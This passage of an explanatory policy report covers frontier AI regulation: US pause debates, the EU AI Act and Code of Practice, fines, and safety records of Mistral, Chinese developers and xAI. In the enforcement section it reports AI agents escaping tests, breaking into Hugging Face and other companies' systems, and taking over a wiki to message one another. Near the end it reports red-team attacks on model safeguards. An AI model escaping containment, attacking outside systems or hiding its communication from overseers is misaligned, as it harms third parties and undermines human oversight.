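David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is strongest against the testing requirements, because a new competitor may not be able to pay for outside tests and resident evaluators as easily as a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, so its investors would benefit from rules that kept competitors out. Exempting smaller companies, as California and New York do, would reduce this problem but would not help a newcomer that had grown just large enough to be covered.

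The charge fits the waiting period less well. Suppose one American developer finishes a powerful model on day 0 and another matches it on day 60. If each must wait 90 days before using its model to build the next one, the first can start on day 90 and the second on day 150. The leader is still 60 days ahead, but both start 90 days later than they otherwise could have.

A foreign competitor that did not have to wait could start on day 60, a month before the American leader. This head start is a stronger objection to Amodei's plan than regulatory capture, and it would remain even if every American executive were sincere. Forlini reports that Altman responded in September by asking for federal regulation and for the government's help in arranging a treaty with China to slow AI development. A treaty would remove the foreign competitor's advantage only if each country could verify that the other's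 developers were also waiting.

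## The EU's regulation of AI developers based elsewhere

American officials and developers are still arguing over a federal law on frontier AI, but the European Union (EU) already has binding rules. Its AI Act applies to the California-based developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because they sell their models in Europe. The Act also carries much heavier fines than California's SB 53. It is less clear whether the EU can fine a developer that loses control of a model before releasing it, as happened several times in 2026.

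### How the AI Act binds foreign developers

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to *Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Offering access over the internet counts, even if it is free, so a developer can come under the Act without an office or data centre in Europe.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the most advanced models, whose misuse or failure could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

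A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate before the main training run begins whether a model will do so. A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it cannot avoid the duties by pointing to its safeguards.

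Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models against theft and cyberattack. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act gives few details about how to carry out these duties. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies many of them. The table draws on two Future of Life Institute documents: *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the Code's safety chapter, and *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

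| Duty under the AI Act | What signatories of the safety chapter promise |
|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Write a framework that sets risk tiers, justifies them and describes the safeguards each tier needs |
| Evaluate the model | Run lighter tests throughout development and a full assessment before the model enters the EU market |
| Report serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then every four weeks, with a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
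| Protect the model | Decide which attackers the security must stop, and take measures to stop them |

Signatories must also give the Commission's AI Office their framework, with a changelog explaining how and why they have changed it. Zhu found that developers failed to identify most of the changes in their revised frameworks, so a complete changelog would make it much harder for them to weaken a commitment unnoticed.

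The Code also contains something close to a pause commitment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes a measure under which signatories will "only proceed with the development", sale or use of a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, seven months before it dropped its own pause commitment. It is still listed as a signatory, so it remains formally committed in Europe to stopping if the risk is too high.

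This promise is weaker than the one Anthropic withdrew, because each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. But the developer has to justify those criteria to a regulator, which its voluntary policy did not require. To fine a company that broke the Code, the Commission would have to show that the company had also breached the Act.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

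Some developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI reluctantly. Google warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", as reported in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed it by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

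A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. If Meta offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it has to fulfil the duties in Article 55 and find its own way of proving that it has done so. The Code therefore puts some pressure even on companies that reject it, because the Commission can ask them to explain why their own methods are as good.

### Powers and fines

The Commission could not enforce these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

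- demand documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary;
- request safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk;
- request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a developer that breaches the Act, refuses access or gives misleading information.

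Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, if a developer in talks with the AI Office offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that offer legally binding. The developer could then no longer cancel its promise by publishing a new version of its framework. Delaware and California had bargained with OpenAI in a similar way, but mostly over who makes safety decisions.

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. If the Commission fined Anthropic in 2027, it would use the company's turnover for 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, about 45% more than in the second, which implies about $11.7 billion for the second quarter. These two quarters alone would allow a fine of:

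0.03 × ($17.0 billion + $11.7 billion) = $0.86 billion

If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the maximum fine rises to about $1.4 billion, even without counting the first quarter. If the Commission decided on a fine before the end of 2026, it would have to use Anthropic's much lower 2025 revenue.

Even a $1.4 billion fine would be only about half of the $2.7 billion in revenue that a three-month pause might cost Anthropic. The Commission must also keep fines proportionate and take into account a company's commitments under the Code, so it might fine a signatory much less than the maximum.

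Losing access to the European market could cost more. Assuming a fifth of Anthropic's revenue comes from Europe, a three-month ban on all its models would cost it about $3.4 billion at third-quarter revenue levels. But European customers would also lose tools they rely on, so the Commission would probably hesitate to order a ban.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in its safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported much lower numbers shortly before the powers took effect. The Commission plans a new European centre for evaluating models, but does not expect it to operate until 2027.

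### The first test

The new powers took effect as developers were admitting that their models had escaped from tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had found information online, guessed passwords and entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Gemini had treated those systems as part of the exercise.

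As its first step, the Commission sent information requests in August to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. It asked the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

The Commission then concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted to know more about the attacks and whether they had affected any organizations in the EU.

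On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had therefore not yet accused either company of breaking the law.

OpenAI's handling of two earlier incidents shows how hard the reporting duty is to enforce. In May its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the incident report the Act required.

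OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and written about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI did report this incident to the EU, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported it promptly or only after researchers discovered the wiki.

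The wiki also exposed a gap in the Code, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that agents filling an abandoned website with messages do not clearly fit either category. California's law had a similar problem with the attack on Hugging Face. Both sets of rules depend mainly on how much harm an incident causes, but a harmless incident can still show that a developer has lost control of its models.

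### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a plausible legal defence. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a developer places the model on the market or puts it into service. Under the Act's recitals, or introductory notes, the duties for general-purpose models should apply once the model is on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and so is difficult to apply to something a company has not yet sold.

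The European Commission argues that a developer's duties cover a model's "entire lifecycle", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. A recital in the AI Act supports this reading, calling for measures to reduce risk throughout the lifecycle. The position also makes practical sense because a model that can break into other companies' systems is dangerous even before it goes on sale. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

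The Commission has a much stronger case if the developer later releases the model than if it never does. It regards every stage of development as part of the same model, so after a release it could ask whether the developer had managed the risks properly beforehand. But Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin warns that a company could say it had shut down the model and moved to another.

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, examines whether the Act also covers models that developers use only inside their own companies. He argues that it often does:

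1. A developer usually has to build the model into a larger system, with tools and permissions, before its staff can make much use of it.
2. The Act treats supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union" as putting it into service.
3. When a developer builds its own model into a system that it puts into service, one of the recitals treats the model as being on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models would then apply, even if the public never gets access.

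Otherwise, Pistillo points out, the Act might cover a company's weaker internal systems while exempting the most powerful ones. He also thinks the separate exemption for scientific research is narrow, because it covers only models that a company develops and uses solely for research. A developer that hopes to sell its model is not developing it solely for research.

Pistillo's argument has two weaknesses in these cases. First, staff who use a model in San Francisco are not using it in the EU, although the Act can also apply if people in the EU use a system's output. Second, he says the Act does not cover testing before internal use, and OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they attacked Hugging Face.

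The Commission could reply that Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". The attacks happened in the real world, but OpenAI meant its test to be isolated, so this exception fits an accidental escape poorly. SB 53 avoids part of the dispute because it explicitly requires large developers to manage the risks of using their models internally.

OpenAI could also object to the timing. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. A court might not allow a fine for what the company did before then. This objection would be weaker for the missing RubyGems report if OpenAI still had not filed it after 2 August.

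The Code gives the Commission another way to press both companies, because its signatories agreed to manage risks before a model reaches the market. Pandit suggests that regulators check whether they have followed the Code. Failing to follow it would not by itself justify a fine, but the company would find it harder to use its signature as evidence that it complies with the Act.

Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, believes the AI Office already has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and expertise. That may be true for models on the market, but more staff would not resolve the dispute over models still in testing.

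### Do developers apply EU rules worldwide?

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies following EU rules outside the EU. They may do so because Europe is too large a market to abandon and a single global product is cheaper than two versions.

AI training fits this theory well. A developer usually trains one model for all its customers, so if the EU requires the developer to test or secure the model during training, customers everywhere benefit. Release is easier to vary by region, because a company can offer a model in America and block access from Europe.

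The best evidence of a Brussels effect comes from the risks that developers' frameworks cover. The Code requires signatories to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, then signed the Code that summer. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers all four risks, including manipulation.

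California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation, so the EU is the more likely cause. OpenAI confirms in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it uses this document to explain how its practices match the Code. Google DeepMind also added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, soon after Google agreed to sign the Code, although Google DeepMind's own research could have led it to the same decision.

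These changes restored or added written commitments, but there is less evidence that they changed what the companies do. The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of releasing three models without publishing the risk tiers that the new document promised. Developers had been writing safety frameworks since 2023, so in some respects the EU adopted their practice.

Some companies have changed their conduct only in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from European users, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after launching it in the United States and Britain. Data protection law caused the Bard delay and was the main issue in Meta's case, so neither example shows that the AI Act's safety duties delay releases.

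European access to the most capable hacking models has also lagged. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the EU access to its cybersecurity model, while Anthropic had not yet agreed to share its Mythos model, according to KFGO. Anthropic later made an offer to the EU's cybersecurity agency. It had delayed because it was deciding which organizations it could trust with a dangerous model, not because it was avoiding European regulation.

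Developers have shown some preference for oversight without penalties. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic favoured having the UK AI Security Institute evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power. But the institute has recruited experts from the leading developers, so the companies may have valued its expertise as well. The Code's drafters attribute this recruitment to higher pay and faster hiring.

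### Pressure to weaken the rules

The American government has objected to the EU's rules from the start. According to Bertuzzi, it accused the Commission in August 2025 of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The same month, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies.

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, citing national security. The European Commission could only assess the consequences for Europeans and warn that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). Regulators can restrict the sale of a model in their own market, but they cannot make a foreign developer supply one when the developer's home government forbids it.

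After the attack on Hugging Face, American politicians from both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). Since American politicians do not oppose every control on AI, part of the American objection to the EU's AI Act is about who controls American companies.

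European companies have pressed for weaker rules too. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone important parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. But in November the Commission proposed changes to the Act in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules.

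The final version postponed many of the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but left the main safety duties for general-purpose models in place. The official text of the Act as of 27 July 2026 shows no changes to the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale or fine their developers. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The safety duties therefore survived a simplification campaign that had removed the climate plan requirement from the EU's due diligence directive. One likely reason is that the duties affect far fewer European companies. The Code was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 developers worldwide would have models with systemic risk, and most of the leading ones are American. The directive would have covered many large European companies, which had a direct interest in weakening it.

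The EU is exposed to American pressure because many European businesses now depend on American AI models as well as American gas. The Commission has proposed favouring European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for AI and cloud computing, but as of June these measures still needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments. Until Europe has stronger alternatives, banning a leading American model would also hurt the companies and public services that use it.

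## Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI as tests of the home-country explanation

The EU's AI Act applies to European and American developers alike. If a developer's home country affects its safety promises, the cause is more likely to be its home politics, investors or government than the Act. European oil companies made larger climate pledges than American ones, apparently because their home countries expected more of them. If AI works the same way, France's Mistral should promise more than its American rivals, and developers from the same country should make similar promises.

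### Mistral and the French government

By signing the Seoul commitments in May 2024, Mistral promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris, Mistral's home city, in February 2025. It had not published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of leading developers. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so the Commission's AI Office may have a framework that the public has not seen. But the Code requires one only from developers of models with systemic risk.

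Mistral's American rivals did better at publishing safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine are American, counting Google DeepMind, which Google owns, and the others are from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The list includes nine of the eleven American companies that signed the Seoul commitments, but not Mistral or the three Chinese signatories.

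Mistral also tried to weaken the EU's AI Act. During negotiations in 2023, the company argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, lobbied for lighter rules. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first.

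The final Act kept binding duties. Less than three months after negotiators agreed on it, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment. This angered some members of the European Parliament, who had heard that lighter rules would help Europe stay independent of American companies. In 2025, Mistral joined the call for a two-year delay, and in an April 2026 policy playbook it asked Europe to simplify regulation and invest in its own AI infrastructure.

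The French government wants an alternative to American technology, its state investment bank owns shares in Mistral, and its armed forces use the company's models. President Macron has publicly encouraged people to use Mistral's chatbot. France therefore has more to gain from Mistral catching up with its rivals than from Mistral promising to pause. Norway had a similar financial interest in Equinor, which still made a broad climate pledge, but Equinor was an established company rather than a challenger.

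Investors have not visibly pushed Mistral to be more cautious either. The Dutch chip equipment maker ASML joined Mistral's call for a delay in July 2025 and became its largest shareholder that September by investing €1.3 billion. American venture capital funds and Nvidia also own shares. There is no public sign that any of these investors asked Mistral for a safety framework.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in September 2026 that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Constantin (2026) reports that Mensch wanted companies to contain their AI agents properly and said Mistral gave its customers tools to monitor them. But Mistral had no plans to slow down. The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards.

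### Does a weaker model need fewer promises?

Mistral told AFP that the Index's framework did not suit how it develops models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. A more specific defence is that Mistral's models are less capable than the best American ones. If criminals can already use a stronger model, a weaker one adds little danger, so its developer may not need elaborate safeguards.

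This could justify weaker safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral has published no framework. Promising to add protections once a model becomes dangerous requires little from a developer whose models are far from that point. Cohere, Naver and G42 do not build the most capable models either, but all three have published frameworks.

The defence has also become less convincing as Mistral's models have improved. Mensch himself described the American lead as "not extremely large". In October 2026 Mistral introduced Mistral Large 4, which it said ranked among the world's top five models on an independent cybersecurity index. The model scored 82% on a test of reproducing and patching real software flaws, the highest score of any model. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that outside tests found weaknesses in the model's coding but supported Mistral's cybersecurity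 claims.

Mistral leads on that test partly because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused the task and so scored close to zero. Mistral presents such refusals as a drawback, since defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it. That argument is reasonable, but attackers can also use a model's ability to prove that a flaw is real.

Mistral let security companies and state authorities test the model before releasing its weights on 29 October (Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026)). Goodtech's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model refuses 96.6% of requests for cyberattacks. However, anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to refuse less, and Mistral cannot recall the copies. A developer that releases weights therefore has more reason to decide in advance which abilities would be too dangerous to release.

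Mistral Large 4 may also be large enough for the EU's strictest duties. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips. If each chip performed about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a plausible rate for this type of chip, the time needed to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would be:

10²⁵ ÷ (3,800 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.6 million seconds, or about 30 days

Training a model of this size often takes longer than a month, so Mistral probably crossed the threshold. If it did, EU law requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not it publishes a promise to do so.

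### What China requires of DeepSeek and Z.ai

DeepSeek and Z.ai, two of China's leading developers, have not published safety frameworks either. Both signed Chinese AI safety commitments in 2024, along with Alibaba and others. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, published the text. Signatories promise to evaluate their models' safety, test their security regularly and assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields". The passages quoted in the Index set no danger thresholds and no conditions for withholding a model.

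Z.ai, then called Zhipu, also signed the Seoul commitments but has not published the framework it promised. DeepSeek did not sign them. AI45Lab, part of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists a framework with thresholds for frontier AI risks on its *Publications* page, so Chinese politics does not prevent such documents.

Chinese companies may have less reason to make voluntary promises because the state already regulates them closely. A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public may have to register its algorithms, pass a security assessment before launch and label AI-made content. The Index's summary of Chinese law lists fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, compared with the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. Chinese regulators can also suspend a service. A company cannot escape these duties by changing its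 own policies, so in that respect they are more durable than American pledges.

Chinese law focuses mainly on the content that models generate. Rules issued in 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that encourages overthrowing the state. Developers use a national technical standard to show that their models meet the security requirements. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addressed frontier AI risks.

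Political censorship and protection against catastrophe require different tests, because a model could reliably refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and still help someone attack a power grid. The 2023 rules also apply to services for the public in China, so they do not cover models that a developer uses only internally, or foreign users who download a model's weights.

China could still adapt this system to catastrophic risks, since its regulators already review AI services before launch. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a government policy document, suggests that China plans national standards for frontier risks. Until those standards become binding, developers that wait for instructions have little guidance on such risks. One of the Index's reviewers called waiting for instructions "complete passivity".

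### xAI and Grok

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is the best test of whether companies from the same place behave alike. Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, it is based in the San Francisco Bay Area and subject to California's safety law. Yet xAI was slower than the other three to adopt a safety framework, and its framework is weaker.

In February 2025 xAI published a draft of its safety framework and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework in August, six weeks after releasing Grok 4. The Index's reviewers considered the framework's thresholds "effectively non-binding" and found that it did not specify who makes safety decisions or what would happen to a release if a model crossed a threshold.

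Musk's control of xAI is a more likely explanation for its safety framework than the company's location. xAI was founded as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. In February 2026 it merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which has since listed its shares. Musk holds most of SpaceX's votes, so other shareholders cannot force xAI to strengthen its framework, just as Meta's shareholders cannot outvote Mark Zuckerberg. The listing does give SpaceX's other shareholders a right to information about serious business risks, and a possible legal claim if SpaceX misleads them.

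The reviewers noted a gap between Musk's statements, which suggest a more cautious company, and xAI's conduct. Musk signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and supported SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. An owner with enough power to impose caution may still decide that catching up with competitors matters more.

Regulators had more influence on xAI when Grok caused visible harm. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X, which xAI also owned, had Grok alter photographs of real people to make them appear undressed. The victims included children. Authorities in several countries responded within weeks:

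| Date in January 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 9 | xAI limits image generation on X to paying users |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily block Grok |
| 12 | Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation into X |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X says it will stop Grok from editing images of real people into revealing clothing |
| 26 | The European Commission opens formal proceedings against X |

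xAI first responded by charging for the feature rather than removing it. It announced the broader restriction only after two countries had blocked Grok and regulators in Britain and California had begun to investigate. The sequence suggests that pressure from host markets and its home state worked, although X was also losing public goodwill. The American federal government sent a different signal. On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would start using Grok.

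These authorities could act quickly because the harm was visible and many countries already had laws against sexual images of children or intimate images made without consent. They had no comparable laws against a vague safety framework. The Grok case shows that several governments can change a developer's conduct within days, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so to prevent a catastrophe.

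### Differences within and between countries

The Future of Life Institute's Index allows a rough comparison of countries. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged the grades for each area and then averaged the area scores. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

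| Company | Home country | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned, based in Britain | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

The five American companies, counting Google DeepMind, average 1.78, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. This difference of 1.04 points is about half the 2.01-point gap between Anthropic and xAI. The Chinese companies differ from one another by at most 0.41 points.

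Even so, the home country seems to matter. Differences between the three countries' averages account for about 53% of the variance in the nine scores. Randomly reassigning the same scores among the companies would give 25% on average. But nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and one company cannot represent Europe.

The grades for safety frameworks show a clearer national pattern. All five American companies had published a framework and none of the others had, so even xAI scored higher than Mistral and every Chinese company. Home country predicts whether a company publishes a framework better than it predicts how good its safety practices are overall. The American companies published theirs before California required it, so state law explains the pattern less well than competition for staff and customers or imitation of Anthropic's first framework.

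The difference is the opposite of the prediction based on oil. Mistral came last even though, according to the Index, the EU leads in regulating AI safety. A company's rank can also change while its home country stays the same. The Independent reported that Alibaba Cloud came last in the previous edition, just behind DeepSeek, while xAI came fourth. Six months later, Alibaba Cloud ranked above xAI.

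### How far to trust the Index

The Index relies mostly on public information, so a company can score poorly because it is secretive rather than unsafe. The institute also sent each company a survey, and the five that answered took the first five places. For the first time since the Index began, xAI did not answer, and it fell from fourth to seventh. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also earns credit for work that outsiders could not otherwise see.

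The Future of Life Institute is also a campaign group. It organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause and says the Index is meant to create "reputational pressure". One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A developer can therefore lose marks for disagreeing or declining to cooperate with the institute.

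These two indicators probably have little direct effect on the overall score. They are two of the ten indicators in one of six areas. If the reviewers weighted all ten equally, the two would make up one-thirtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.14 points on a scale that ends at 4.3. That is as large as the gap between DeepSeek and Mistral, so their order at the bottom means little, but it is far too small to explain why Mistral scored 2.33 points less than Anthropic. Hostility to Musk is also an unlikely reason for xAI's low grade, since he gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and the outside experts chose the grades.

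The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the scores do not reflect the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face or the release of Mistral Large 4.

A technical test gives some support for the finding that American companies differ widely. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tried to get four American models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. Google DeepMind had come third in the Index with a much better framework than xAI's, so a detailed framework does not guarantee that a model's safeguards will work.
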